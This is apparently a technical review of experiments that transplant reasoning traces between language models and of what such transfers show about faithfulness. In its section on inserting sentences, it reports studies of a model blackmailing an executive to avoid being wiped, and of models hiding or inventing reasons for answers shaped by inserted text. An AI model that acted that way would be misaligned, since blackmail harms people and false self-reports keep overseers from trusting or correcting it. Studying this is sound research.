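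On MMLU-Pro, by contrast, the recipients already differed before receiving any of the trace, and they stayed in roughly the same order through much of it. They often chose the right option before the donor named it in the trace, so their own knowledge accounts for part of the apparent transfer. The ZebraLogic results fall in between. A recipient must get every cell of the grid right, and with closed traces the donor had stated about 83% of the cells on average by the time a recipient first succeeded. The recipient could fill in the rest by elimination.

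Open traces on AIME give the best evidence that something other than the answer transfers, since 88.1% of first correct answers came before the trace stated the answer. Cheng and colleagues counted the answer as stated once the right number appeared anywhere in the trace, even as an intermediate result. This rule can mark the answer as stated too early but not too late, so 88.1% is a conservative estimate. The same rule may slightly inflate the 94.5% for closed traces.

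Counting first successes also has a weakness, because a recipient gets a new chance with each longer portion of the trace. A recipient that solves a problem in 30% of its attempts without help would get at least three out of five right about 16% of the time, and would do so at least once in six such rounds about 66% of the time. Some of the early successes were probably on problems that the recipient could sometimes solve without the trace. But Cheng and colleagues report that accuracy generally rose as recipients saw more of the trace, which luck on repeated attempts would not explain.

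To find out what helped, they examined 494 AIME cases in which the recipient had failed without a trace and then succeeded before the answer appeared. An AI judge found that the donor's text mainly supplied an approach in 48% of them and concrete intermediate results in 47%. The judge's labels matched a manual check in 42 of 50 cases. One donor trace, for a game in which players remove one or four tokens, defined the losing positions and proposed to work them out from small cases. Another concerned three whole numbers that add up to 300, and it had reduced a long condition on them to

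100(ab + bc + ca) − abc = 2,000,000.

The recipient still had to see that this forces one of the numbers to be 100, and then count the possibilities.

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether agreement among recipients could show when a partial trace is good enough. With closed traces on AIME, stopping as soon as two recipients agreed lowered accuracy by 27 points compared with the donor. Waiting until all four recipients gave the same answer for two consecutive portions raised accuracy by 1.5 points and used 82% of the donor's text. Recipients that read the same incomplete reasoning often agree on a wrong answer, so their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right.

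### Help with problems the recipient cannot solve

*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, a 2026 paper by Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues at Apple, gives an example of an idea that might transfer. An AIME problem from 1989 becomes easy once the solver knows that

n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)².

The problem is to find the square root of 31 × 30 × 29 × 28 + 1. With n = 28, the identity gives 784 + 84 + 1 = 869. A trace that ends just after the identity contains the key idea but not the answer.

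Bachmann and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B increasingly long portions of traces from Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b on the 2025 AIME problems. With as little as 20% of a trace, the small model solved problems it had not solved before, and its accuracy kept rising as it received more. Two older models that don't reason at length, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, also improved when they received part of a written solution by Qwen3-235B.

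Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. For each of ten models, they collected mathematics problems that the model had solved at most once in eight attempts. They then started its reasoning with the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a trace from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B or QwQ-32B and let it continue. They call the success rate guidability. It ranged from 3.0% to 9.2% on the problems that were this hard for all ten models, and from 19.7% to 35.0% on each model's own list of hard problems, averaging 26.7%.

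Even these figures overstate how much the inserted excerpts helped, because 18.6% of them already contained the correct answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter model based on R1 solved 43.0% of its hard problems after 80% of a trace, but 46.2% of those excerpts already contained the answer, so the model must have rejected or lost the right answer in some cases. On programming problems, where success rates were higher, the same model did better when it had to answer immediately after 80% of a trace (66.0%) than when it could keep reasoning (60.8%).

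There is also no baseline for how often the models would have solved these problems in a fresh attempt. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has about a 50% chance of solving it at most once in eight attempts, which would put the problem on the list of hard ones. Some of the 26.7% therefore comes from problems the models would have solved in a fresh attempt anyway.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Li and Goyal's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, also one of Cheng's recipients, solved 20.8% of its hard problems when given the first 20% of a trace. Only 5.4% of these excerpts contained the answer, so the help was probably real. Bachmann and colleagues emphasise that such help exists, while Li and Goyal emphasise how far it falls short of the guide's ability. Help seems to be largest on problems slightly too hard for the recipient, and it nearly disappears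 on problems that no model of its size solved.

Li and Goyal tested whether the foreign text itself was the obstacle. They gave all 15 models in their study partial foreign traces for problems that each model always solved on its own, and success stayed between 98.1% and 99.7%. They conclude that the recipients' abilities are the limit. The test shows that a correct foreign trace doesn't disrupt a model that can already solve the problem, but it can't show whether a struggling model has more trouble using another model's writing than its own, because a recipient that ignored the trace on an easy problem would score just as well.

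### Whether the author matters when the trace is misleading

Li and Goyal's other test, recoverability, checks whether a model can return to the right problem after a distraction. They took questions that a model could solve, cut off its reasoning partway through, and inserted the words "Wait. Let me think" followed by the first 20% of a trace about an unrelated question. On 200 mathematics questions that all 15 models had solved in eight out of eight attempts, the models recovered 74.9% of the time on average. On programming questions, the figure was 59.1%.

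A model's usual accuracy was a poor predictor of how often it recovered. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest mathematics score of the 15 models, 82.6%, but recovered 33.4% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B scored 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time.

The main version of this test used distracting traces that the tested model had written itself. Li and Goyal repeated it with distracting traces from five other models. The recovery rate changed by less than five points for 14 of the 15 models and rose by 8.2 for the other. The subject of the inserted text seems to matter far more than which model wrote it, at least when the text is about the wrong problem. This gives some reassurance about experiments that mix a model's own traces with those of other models, such as the one in which Yang and colleagues drew their traces for altered questions from a pool of five models.

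Qwen3-32B recovered more often when the foreign text was inserted later in its reasoning, with a recovery rate of 32.5% for insertions at the start and 82.5% for insertions four fifths of the way through. When Li and Goyal kept the first paragraph of the model's own trace, in which it usually restates the question, recovery after an early insertion rose from 32.5% to 75.0%. A full transplant always replaces this opening with the donor's, which restates the right problem if the donor had the same question and the wrong one if the question was altered.

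A model's difficulty recovering from distractions can pass to another model in training. Li and Goyal trained small models on correct solutions by AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. The students of AM-Thinking-32B scored about as well as the others on ordinary problems but, like their teacher, recovered less often from distractions. Since the solutions were all correct, the students must have picked up this weakness from the way their teacher reasons. Further training with reinforcement learning raised their recovery rate by 15 to 29 points.

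### How much depends on the donor and how much on the recipient

Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026) ran the largest crossed design in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*. They paired four donors with seven recipients of 2 to 70 billion parameters on four question sets, two in arithmetic, one in science and one in common sense. Each recipient received the donor's trace in its prompt, with an instruction to use the logic provided. This is a weaker intervention than a transplant, because the trace doesn't appear as the recipient's own reasoning.

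The recipients reached the donor's conclusion in about 96% of cases on the arithmetic sets and about 81% on the others. The prompt for the donors asked them to end with the final answer, so the recipients may often have copied it. The more informative results concern cases in which a trace changed a recipient's answer:

- **Repair.** When the recipient had been wrong on its own, a correct trace led it to the right answer in 64% to 74% of cases, depending on the question set.
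- **Harm.** Each donor also rewrote its own trace to contain a fatal error and left out the final answer. This led recipients to abandon 28% to 49% of the answers that they had got right on their own.

On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, repair rates ranged from 49% to 99% across the seven recipients but only from 67% to 73% across the four donors. Harm rates varied more across donors (15% to 77%) than across recipients (27% to 63%). Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the benefit of another model's trace depends mostly on the recipient and the harm mostly on the donor.

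Both halves of this conclusion need qualifying. The donor with the lowest harm rate, a 14-billion-parameter R1 model, often returned a correct trace when asked to corrupt its reasoning, so its 15% shows little about how recipients respond to flawed reasoning. Without it, harm still ranges over 45 points across the other donors, so the pattern holds but is weaker. People and an AI judge also checked a sample of the corrupted traces. Where they all agreed, they found about a quarter incoherent, and these traces may have confused recipients without misleading them.

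The repair rates depend on the recipients' scores without a trace, and some of those scores look too low. Llama-3.1-70B solved only 304 of 833 school mathematics problems without a trace, which suggests that it answered without writing out any steps. A trace could then help just by supplying some reasoning, and the recipient might have done as well with its own. Gemma3-12B got 50 of 757 four-option science questions right without a trace, far fewer than guessing would produce, so the scoring program probably failed to read its answers. Its 95% repair rate on those questions may be mostly due to better formatting.

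Size was no protection from corrupted traces. The 14-billion-parameter Phi4 resisted them better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama on all four sets.

Access to the correct evidence doesn't reliably protect a recipient from another model's wrong answer either. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) examined cases in which a model gave up a correct answer after a message from another model it was working with. Two annotators read 60 of the recipients' traces and agreed almost perfectly that the recipient had cited the relevant evidence and then followed the other model's wrong answer. Asking recipients to reason step by step didn't reliably prevent this.

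### Silent traces in smaller models

None of these traces came from a prompt with a cue. Macar and colleagues, like Linzmayer and Elhadad, transplanted R1-14B's silent traces back into R1-14B. The only test of silent traces in other models is *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, which the independent researcher intentionallydense published on a personal site. It used 36 questions and two recipient models, so it carries less weight than the larger studies.

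The author ran the same transplant resampling on silent traces from Macar's data. The recipients were a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had also trained on R1's output, and Qwen3-1.7B, which has a different origin.

With no inserted text, each recipient model chose the cued answer about 30% of the time. With the whole trace inserted, the R1-based model chose it 93% of the time and Qwen3-1.7B 77% of the time. On the 28 questions for which Macar and colleagues had published comparable data, R1-14B's own rate had risen from 30% to 99%. The figures for whole traces probably include some cases where the model copied the answer from the trace.

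The author then ran a control with traces that R1-14B had written without a cue and that ended in the correct answer. These changed the recipients' answers about as much as the cued traces did. For the R1-based model, the share of answers that matched the trace rose by 63 percentage points after the cued traces and 57 after the correct ones. For Qwen3-1.7B, it rose by 47 and 48 points. Both recipients seem to follow R1-14B's reasoning in general, not the cued traces in particular. This control is close to the one missing from the earlier cue studies, though traces that reached the same wrong answer without a cue would have been a better match.

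Qwen3-1.7B's average hides large differences between questions, which the author linked to its prior answers:

| Qwen3-1.7B's response | Questions | Cued answer, no trace | Correct answer, no trace | Cued answer after cued trace | Correct answer after correct trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed both traces | 18 | 41% | 33% | 96% | 97% |
| Followed only the correct trace | 7 | 1% | 49% | 15% | 98% |
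| Followed only the cued trace | 6 | 34% | 5% | 97% | 23% |

Four other questions fitted none of these patterns. The recipient followed a trace to an answer that it sometimes gave without the trace, and mostly resisted a trace to an answer that it almost never gave. Whether the answer was right made no visible difference. The author therefore attributes the resistance to the answers the model already tended to give, not to an ability to detect biased reasoning.

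The groups are small, and the author formed them after seeing the results. The scoring program also discarded about 6% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses, including more than half of those on three questions, because it couldn't parse their format. Still, the pattern agrees with Cheng's results on MMLU-Pro, where the recipients' prior knowledge accounted for much of their success.

### Whether traces transfer better between related models

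The R1-based model followed both traces on 29 of 35 questions, and Qwen3-1.7B did so on 18. Reasoning may transfer better between related models, but the selection of questions could also explain the gap. Macar and colleagues chose questions on which R1-14B was easy to sway, and a model that learned from the same teacher may be easy to sway on the same ones.

Other evidence is mixed. Bachmann and colleagues found that Qwen3-0.6B gained more from Qwen3-32B's traces than from gpt-oss-20b's, but the two donors differ in more than family, so family may not explain the difference. Pal and colleagues found that two models agreed more often when one of them had written the shared trace than when a third model had, so part of a trace's effect seems specific to the model that wrote it. In *Reasoning Relay*, small Gemma and Llama models continued partial solutions by larger models from the same family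 or a different one, and the combined solutions were often as accurate as the originals.

Li and Goyal's results count against a strong family effect. Qwen3-1.7B, which was trained on Qwen3-235B's output, solved 25.6% of its hard problems with guidance from that model, compared with 33.4% with guidance from DeepSeek-R1 and 31.1% from QwQ-32B. The smaller of two models trained on QwQ-32B's output did worse with guidance from QwQ-32B than from any other model. A model may be more likely to follow a related model's trace without benefiting more from it.

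### What a transfer shows about the donor

A successful transfer shows that the trace contained enough for a particular recipient to reach the donor's answer, but that may be very little. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a one-sentence trace, "the answer is 5", which most people would not call reasoning. The paper therefore gives weaker models growing portions of a stronger model's trace and averages their accuracy over all the portions, so a trace that helps only in its last line scores low. A trace that gave the answer in its first line would score high, so the paper adds a second measure to penalise that.

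A transfer also shows that the recipient can use good reasoning when someone supplies it, though not that it relies on its own in the same way. What it shows about the donor is more limited still. In the medical calculations, QwQ-32B was right 36% of the time with an empty trace and 38% of the time with its own, so its average accuracy hardly depended on writing the trace. The same traces took Nemotron-1.5B from 10% with an empty trace to 34%. They were useful to a model that couldn't do the calculations and made almost no difference to the score of the model that wrote them. (QwQ-32B may have relied on them for some questions and lost others because of them, which an average would hide.)

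A trace can also transfer well even if it misdescribes how the donor reached its answer. R1-14B's silent traces led two other models to the cued answer most of the time, but none of these traces mentions the professor whose remark had made R1-14B more likely to give that answer. Bachmann and colleagues print part of a trace in which Qwen3-0.6B makes no progress in a long attempt at a competition problem, then gives the correct answer, 80, labeled as a guess. Any recipient could copy that answer and be right, although the donor's steps had not led to it. Cheng and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence that the traces are faithful explanations.

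Traces that people find clearer also don't necessarily make other models more accurate. Pal and colleagues asked 15 computer science and healthcare researchers to rate the clarity of traces for some of the medical questions. The researchers rated gpt-oss-20b's traces as much less clear than DAPO-Qwen-32B's, but the five models were about equally accurate when given either donor's traces (39% and 38%).

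A failed transfer is just as hard to interpret, because a donor may rely entirely on a trace that another model can't use. Models leave out steps they perform reliably, and a weaker recipient may need those steps. Models also differ in what they find difficult. Bachmann and colleagues measured how likely Qwen2.5-7B was to finish a problem correctly from each point in its solution. In one solution, the chance rose sharply after a simple piece of arithmetic that the model usually got wrong, though it had just done harder arithmetic without trouble. A recipient that found the simple arithmetic easy would have gained almost nothing from that line.

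## When the transplanted text is not what the model would have written

Every transplant gives the recipient text that it did not write in that place. The recipient could easily have written some of these texts, such as a silent trace moved to the same question without the cue, but it almost certainly would not have written the Neptune trace after the question about Vulcan. Results from the first kind of transplant are better evidence of how the recipient uses its own reasoning.

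Macar and colleagues call text on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it from the preceding part of the trace, and off-policy if it could not. In machine learning, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action, which for a language model is the next token. Even a sentence the model wrote itself becomes off-policy when a researcher copies it into another trace where the model would not have written it.

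### Overlap

If doctors never give a drug to children, their records can't show how it affects children, and any estimate for children is an extrapolation from adults. Statisticians therefore look for overlap, which means that every kind of patient has some chance of getting each treatment. In a reasoning transplant, overlap means that the recipient has some chance of writing the donor's trace in its own context.

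When medical records contain no treated children, a researcher studying them can see the lack of overlap. In a transplant, the researcher creates the missing case, so the gap is no longer visible. The researcher can paste any text after any question, sample a thousand answers and report a narrow margin of error, but the results won't show whether the model would ever have written that text after that question.

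The result still shows how the model responds to the transplanted text. But most researchers want to know whether the model depends on its reasoning in normal use, where the trace and the question nearly always match. A model can learn to answer in line with its reasoning without learning what to do when the reasoning is about a different question. Two models that use their own traces in the same way might therefore respond differently to the Neptune trace.

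More careful technique doesn't remove this problem, because estimating the natural indirect effect requires the traces that the altered question would have produced. If the edit to the question is large, the original question would almost never produce those traces. A smaller edit or a milder cue makes those traces more likely under the original question, but it may also affect the answer less.

### Calculating the mismatch

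A researcher with access to the recipient's weights can measure the mismatch without sampling anything. The researcher runs the donor's trace through the model twice, once after the donor's question and once after the recipient's, and compares the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. For a trace r of n tokens, with x₁ as the donor's question and x₀ as the recipient's,

gap per token = [log P(r | x₁) − log P(r | x₀)] / n

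With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Researchers already use similar calculations for other purposes. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares the average log-probability of a final answer given the question with and without a trace. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) uses a closer method, keeping one response fixed and comparing the model's next-token probabilities at each point under an original and an altered prompt.

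Here are some invented figures for a Neptune trace of 200 tokens.

| Part of the trace | Tokens | Average log-probability after the Neptune question | Average log-probability after the Vulcan question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening words | 20 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Words specific to Neptune | 10 | −0.20 | −3.20 |
| Everything else | 170 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Whole trace | 200 | −0.40 | −0.55 |

The gap of 0.15 nats per token adds up to 30 nats over 200 tokens, so the model is e³⁰ times, or about ten trillion times, more likely to write this exact trace after the Neptune question than after the Vulcan one. The whole gap comes from ten tokens. The per-token average doesn't show how large the mismatch is or where it occurs, so a researcher should also report the total and which tokens it comes from.

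A cue can greatly change the probability of an answer while leaving the overlap almost intact. Suppose again that a model makes 11 choices as it reasons, and that a cue raises the chance of favouring B from 50% to 60% at each one. The total gap averages 11 × (0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8), or about 0.22 nats, so a typical trace is only about 1.25 times as probable with the cue as without it. With 101 choices, the factor is still below 8, although the cue raises the share of B answers from 50% to about 98%. If the trace mentioned the professor, a large gap would appear at that point, so researchers can also use the gap to detect traces that are not silent.

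The calculation has to change when the donor is another model, because the question stays the same. The researcher can compare the donor's trace with traces the recipient wrote, scoring both under the recipient. A low score for the donor's trace suggests a mismatch, but a high score doesn't rule one out. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports such scores for traces on 120 programming problems. For every model except two from the Kimi family, the model's own traces were less predictable to it, on average, than traces from other models.

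Text can be more predictable, word by word, than anything the model normally writes, so it can score well and still be off-policy. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. Its average log-probability is −0.51 per toss, compared with about −0.67 for a typical sequence, but it would almost never occur. A researcher should therefore check that a foreign trace scores within the range of the recipient's own traces, and treat a score above that range as a warning, as well as one below it.

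### Inserting one sentence

Macar and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy text directly. In their blackmail scenario, the model acts as an email assistant at a fictional consulting firm. It learns from the emails that an executive named Kyle plans to wipe it at 5 pm and is having an affair. The researchers edited the model's trace by inserting sentences that might discourage it from threatening him, such as ones that express doubt, raise an ethical concern or suggest a pause.

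The off-policy sentences were handwritten or taken from other models' traces or the same model's other runs. To get on-policy sentences, the researchers had the model generate many possible next sentences from the trace so far and kept those with the intended meaning. They inserted the sentences at the five positions in each trace that most influenced the outcome, and found a similar pattern at random positions.

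They then compared the 128 characters before each insertion with the 128 after it. The table gives the percentage of insertions that had no local effect, meaning the model continued as if the sentence were not there.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1 | 25.7 | 24.2 |
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 14.0 | 9.2 |
| Same model, another run | 27.6 | 17.8 | 22.5 |
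| Resampled at that point | 11.4 | 7.1 | 32.3 |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored foreign sentences more than twice as often as resampled ones. But this difference is too small to explain why resampled sentences sometimes reversed the model's final decision while foreign sentences barely affected it. Foreign sentences changed the model's immediate plan in 62% to 65% of cases, compared with 67% for resampled ones, so the model must often have returned to its old plan later. The rest of the trace still contained the reasons for that plan, even after a sentence of doubt was inserted.

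Two of the printed examples suggest why a resampled sentence might last longer. In one, the model had noted that only Kyle could start the wipe and that he needed his passcode to do it. The researchers inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this", and the model went on to discuss his keycard. In the other, the model had speculated that Kyle's lover might have the passcode and could interfere. After the resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", the model dropped the idea and considered writing to the board instead.

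The resampled sentence referred to a particular claim, while the handwritten one would have fit almost anywhere. Sentences the model would write itself tend to be specific to their context, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of being on-policy from the effect of being specific. Either way, a researcher who used only generic sentences that the model didn't write would have underestimated how much the model's decision depended on its written reasoning.

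Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent write sentences using the model's log-probabilities, so that it could choose wording the model was likely to produce. These sentences still had less effect on blackmail than the resampled ones. This is another reason not to take a small log-probability gap as proof that a transplant is sound, though a large gap is still a warning sign.

A null result from on-policy text is more informative than one from foreign text. Sentences in which the model said its own survival came first had almost no effect on blackmail, whether they were foreign or resampled. The model could have written the resampled sentences itself, so unfamiliarity can't explain why they had so little effect.

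The pattern is different in mathematics, where resampled sentences had no local effect in 32.3% of cases, compared with only 9.2% for handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a remark about strategy does. Resampled sentences still had the largest average local effect, 3.84 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 3.49 to 3.59 for the others, so their effect was apparently strong when they had one.

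### Off-policy text that changes the answer

Off-policy text can also have a very large effect. In an experiment reported in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, researchers asked models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always include Einstein. They then inserted a deliberately crude line into the reasoning that no ordinary run would contain. It told the model to avoid Einstein because he was human and the model hated humans.

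Without the line, the expected item appeared in more than 99% of lists. With it, the item appeared in 26.4% of lists from DeepSeek-R1, 8.1% from Qwen3-235B and 7.8% from Qwen3-8B. A milder line, which gave a plausible excuse for leaving the item out, had less effect on DeepSeek-R1, where the item appeared in 43.6% of lists, and about as much on the Qwen models (7.1% and 13.9%).

The inserted lines give the model more specific direction than the sentences in the blackmail experiment. A line that rules out Einstein specifies a change to the answer, and the model can make that change without giving up anything else in its trace. A remark such as "I'm not sure" leaves the model to decide what to do. Transplanting text the model wouldn't have written therefore doesn't bias estimates of its reasoning's influence in a predictable direction. The estimate can be too low if the model disregards the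 text, and too high if the text acts as an instruction the model would never have given itself.

### From one sentence to a whole closed trace

Transplanting a whole closed trace should, in most respects, affect the answer more than inserting a single sentence. When only one sentence is inserted, the model's own reasoning still surrounds it and can lead the model back to its original course. A full transplant removes that reasoning, so only the question and the model's general knowledge can counteract the new text. The recipient also has to answer at once, so it can't return to its old plan in the next paragraph, as the blackmail models seem to have done.

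The earlier sentences of a long trace also become context for the later ones. After several sentences about two sea gods, almost any model would predict another sentence about them, whatever the question was. The mismatch is therefore likely to be largest where the trace first departs from the recipient's question, and smaller afterwards. This may not hold in arithmetic, where every line can repeat a number that contradicts the question.

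Foreign traces may not understate reliance as much as foreign sentences did in the blackmail scenario. A researcher could test this by transplanting many traces for the same pair of questions and plotting how often the recipient follows each trace against its log-probability gap. If the rate barely changed as the gap grew, poor overlap would matter little for that model and task. If the rate rose or fell steeply, the average rate across all traces would mostly reflect how unusual the donor's text was.

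### When the recipient can tell that the text is foreign

An off-policy trace creates a further problem if the recipient identifies it as foreign and treats it differently because of it. Wang and colleagues' study of prefills measured two possible problems: detection, which is whether the model correctly identifies inserted text when asked, and resistance, which is whether its final answer departs from the position in that text.

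One experiment used low-stakes choices, such as indie versus blockbuster games, and kept only questions on which a model gave the same answer to seven rewordings. The researchers then inserted the start of a line of reasoning that leaned towards the other option, cut off mid-sentence, and let the model continue. Afterwards they asked the model whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else.

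Claude Opus 4.5 detected inserted reasoning with 67.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of inserted text that the model flags and the share of its own text that it accepts. Opus 4.5 never flagged its own text, so 67.6% means that it flagged about 35% of the insertions. It resisted 48.6% of them.

The two measures had little to do with each other across models, types of insertion and directions of argument, with a correlation of only 0.08. For Opus 4.5 with inserted reasoning, the published shares imply roughly this breakdown:

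| | Resisted the inserted position | Followed the inserted position |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged the text as foreign** | 24% | 11% |
| **Did not flag it** | 25% | 40% |

Within this one model, resistance was higher in runs with a flag (about 69%) than in runs without one (about 38%). Detection may have caused the resistance, but the reverse is also possible, because the detection question came after the model had answered. If the reasoning favoured one option and the model had chosen the other, it could notice the contradiction and infer that the reasoning was not its own. Opus 4.5 cited such contradictions in some of its explanations.

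Either kind of response can distort the results of a transplant. If a recipient discounts a trace because it seems foreign, the experiment will underestimate how much the model relies on reasoning it wrote itself. If a recipient returns to its usual answer without flagging anything, the result looks the same, but the cause may only be that it already strongly favored that answer. Asking the recipient afterwards and discarding the runs it flags doesn't solve this. In the table above, that would remove many runs in which the model followed the text and keep half of those in which it resisted.

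The style of inserted text seems to affect whether a model flags it, and the content whether the model resists it. When another model reworded the text without changing its argument, the odds that Opus 4.5 flagged it rose almost fivefold, but the model's resistance hardly changed. Resistance depended much more on whether the text argued against the model's usual preference, which multiplied the odds of resistance by 6.5 to 32 across the eight models. A recipient model's resistance to a donor trace may therefore depend more on the model's prior answer than on whether the writing is recognisably foreign.

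The figures for Opus 4.5 do not apply directly to transplants into a real trace, because Wang and colleagues had to put the imitation in the visible response, with a tag marking it as thinking. When they let Opus 4.5 explain its verdicts, 97% of the explanations that flagged inserted reasoning cited an odd structure, mainly this tag, which the model rarely writes in reply to a casual question. The test may have measured the model's reaction to the format more than to the reasoning.

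Small formatting faults can have a similar effect. In another of their tests, the evaluation software added hidden tags to some messages when reloading them. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that it had not written the text, and its verdicts changed substantially once the researchers removed the tags. Putting a model's own traces back under their original question would reveal such faults.

The open-weight models in the study almost never flagged inserted text, which is somewhat reassuring about published transplants, since most use such models. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* They edited real traces from four large open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V3.2, on questions covering graduate-level science, specialist knowledge and competition mathematics.

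The researchers changed half of the traces and told the models that a change was possible. The models' accuracy at detecting changes was generally only a little above the 50% that guessing would give, and often not significantly so. This held even when the researchers replaced the whole trace with another model's trace for the same problem, or deleted its second half. Without the warning, the models did no better than chance. When asked to find a change inside an unfinished trace while they continued reasoning, the models did about the same or worse.

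When Napa and colleagues told the models that someone had inserted a step and asked where, the models found an irrelevant step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time on the specialist-knowledge questions. They almost never located a reworded or deleted step. These results suggest that open-weight recipients rarely recognize that a fluent trace about the right problem is foreign. Obviously irrelevant text is easier to find, and so is more likely to provoke an unusual response.

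### How models process their own text

A model may respond differently to foreign text even if it can't identify it. Chat models predict the next token with more certainty when reading their own text, and G. and Lindsey traced part of this effect to surprise. They took a fixed context in Llama-3.1-70B, appended one token of varying probability, and measured the uncertainty of the next prediction. Uncertainty rose roughly in proportion to how much more surprising the token was than the model's predictions implied it would be. Pushing the model's internal state in the direction that represented high surprise also raised its uncertainty, so surprise is probably one cause.

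Another of their experiments was similar to an ordinary transplant, because the foreign text was the model's own writing for a different prompt. The researchers asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but started its reply with "Haggis is", words it had produced when asked to describe haggis. The model was more uncertain over the next few hundred tokens than when the same words followed the request about haggis. The same thing happened for all eight subjects they tried, from sport to philosophers. A donor trace can therefore be unfamiliar to the recipient even when it comes from the same model.

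Greater uncertainty can affect what a transplant measures, particularly with an open trace. A recipient that is less certain at each step will tend to produce more varied continuations, and fewer of them may reach the donor's conclusion. The share of answers matching the donor's would then fall, even if the recipient relied on the trace as much as on its own reasoning. The effect on the final answer is unknown, because G. and Lindsey measured uncertainty about tokens in chat responses from non-reasoning models.

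They also found that this uncertainty is separate from the model's ability to report a prefill. Just before the model gave its verdict, they replaced its stored representation of the user's prompt with that of a different prompt. This could change the verdict from "not prefilled" to "prefilled" even though the reply was the same, and the change did not pass through the model's representation of surprise. The model apparently checks whether text fits the prompt only when asked, so its verdict is a poor guide to how the text affected it earlier. This may help explain why detection and resistance were so weakly related in the prefill study.

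*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) found a similar separation with much cruder edits. As each of 19 open-weight models answered simple factual questions, the software replaced every "the" with an unrelated word, such as "scarf". In all 19 models, average surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a token) over the eight tokens after each replacement was higher than in an unaltered answer to the same question, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats. Yet the models reported that a word had been replaced in fewer than 0.1% of their replies.

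In 13% of its replies, gpt-oss-20b, the model with the largest rise, remarked that a word was out of place. Qwen2.5-14B had a rise only a third as large but made such remarks in 46% of its replies. The experiment is not evidence of self-recognition, because any model would find "scarf" surprising there. The edits were also in the answer, not in a reasoning trace. Still, the experiment shows that a model can respond strongly to altered text without commenting on it. The recipient of a transplant may therefore have behaved abnormally even if it raised no objection.

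### Asking the model why its answer changed

A researcher might question the model to try to find out whether the inserted reasoning mattered. The experiment on lists tested this approach by asking models, for example, why they had not mentioned Einstein. Another model judged whether each reply gave the inserted reason and presented it as part of the answering model's own decision. The percentages are the share of replies that did both.

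| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude line about hating humans | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Plausible excuse | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

Most of the other replies gave reasons unrelated to the inserted line, such as a wish to cover a range of scientific fields. The line had removed the expected item from most of the lists, but anyone relying on these explanations would have concluded that it had little influence.

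An inability to refer to the inserted text can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3-235B acknowledged the plausible excuse about four times as often as the crude line, so it could often report an inserted reason that was harmless. The researchers found internal activity associated with flattery and dishonesty while Qwen3-8B gave its invented explanations, but they checked only that model, and such associations do not establish a motive.

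Some of the acknowledgement rates may be too low. The researchers point out that their strict rule excludes vaguer admissions. The paper also describes the follow-up question inconsistently, first as asked only when the item was missing, and later as asked in all 30,000 runs with an inserted line. If the second description is right, some models were asked to explain omissions they had not made. DeepSeek-R1 kept the expected item in 43.6% of lists after the plausible excuse, so its 35.3% rate could be as high as 63% among lists that left the item out. The same correction would raise its rate for the crude line only from 5.1% to about 7%.

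A small case study with DeepSeek-R1 suggests that where text appears affects whether a model treats it as its own. The researchers asked the model for the five most important American presidents and supplied a crude line against Abraham Lincoln. When the line was in the user's message, the model explained that the user had asked it to leave Lincoln out. When the line was in the reasoning, the model continued it as its own decision, then told the user that the list had emphasised other themes. The system prompt described the reasoning as private, which may have encouraged the model to conceal it. Still, the difference is a reason to be careful with imitation traces placed in a visible response.

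## What following or resisting a foreign trace shows

A recipient can give the donor's answer for several reasons. It may work through the donor's steps and reach the conclusion they support, or it may copy an answer stated in the trace. It may mistake the trace for its own finished reasoning and defer to it without checking. Or it may have favoured that answer before reading the trace.

A baseline takes care of most of the recipient's earlier preference. Suppose that a share q of runs adopt the donor's answer because of the trace, and that the rest answer as they would have without it. If the recipient gives that answer in a share p of runs without the trace and a share f with it, then

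f = q + (1 − q)p, so q = (f − p) / (1 − p)

Suppose a recipient gives the donor's answer in 75% of runs when it has the donor's trace. If it would give that answer 10% of the time without the trace, it has adopted the answer from the trace in about 72% of runs, but if it would give it 70% of the time anyway, the figure is only about 17%. These estimates are rough, because a trace can also push some runs away from the answer it supports.

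Deference is harder to classify. The text between the reasoning markers is normally the model's own, so a model that trusts this text without rechecking it does rely on its trace. But it would accept a bad argument in the trace as readily as a good one, so a high rate of following may mean only that the model accepts whatever conclusion it finds there.

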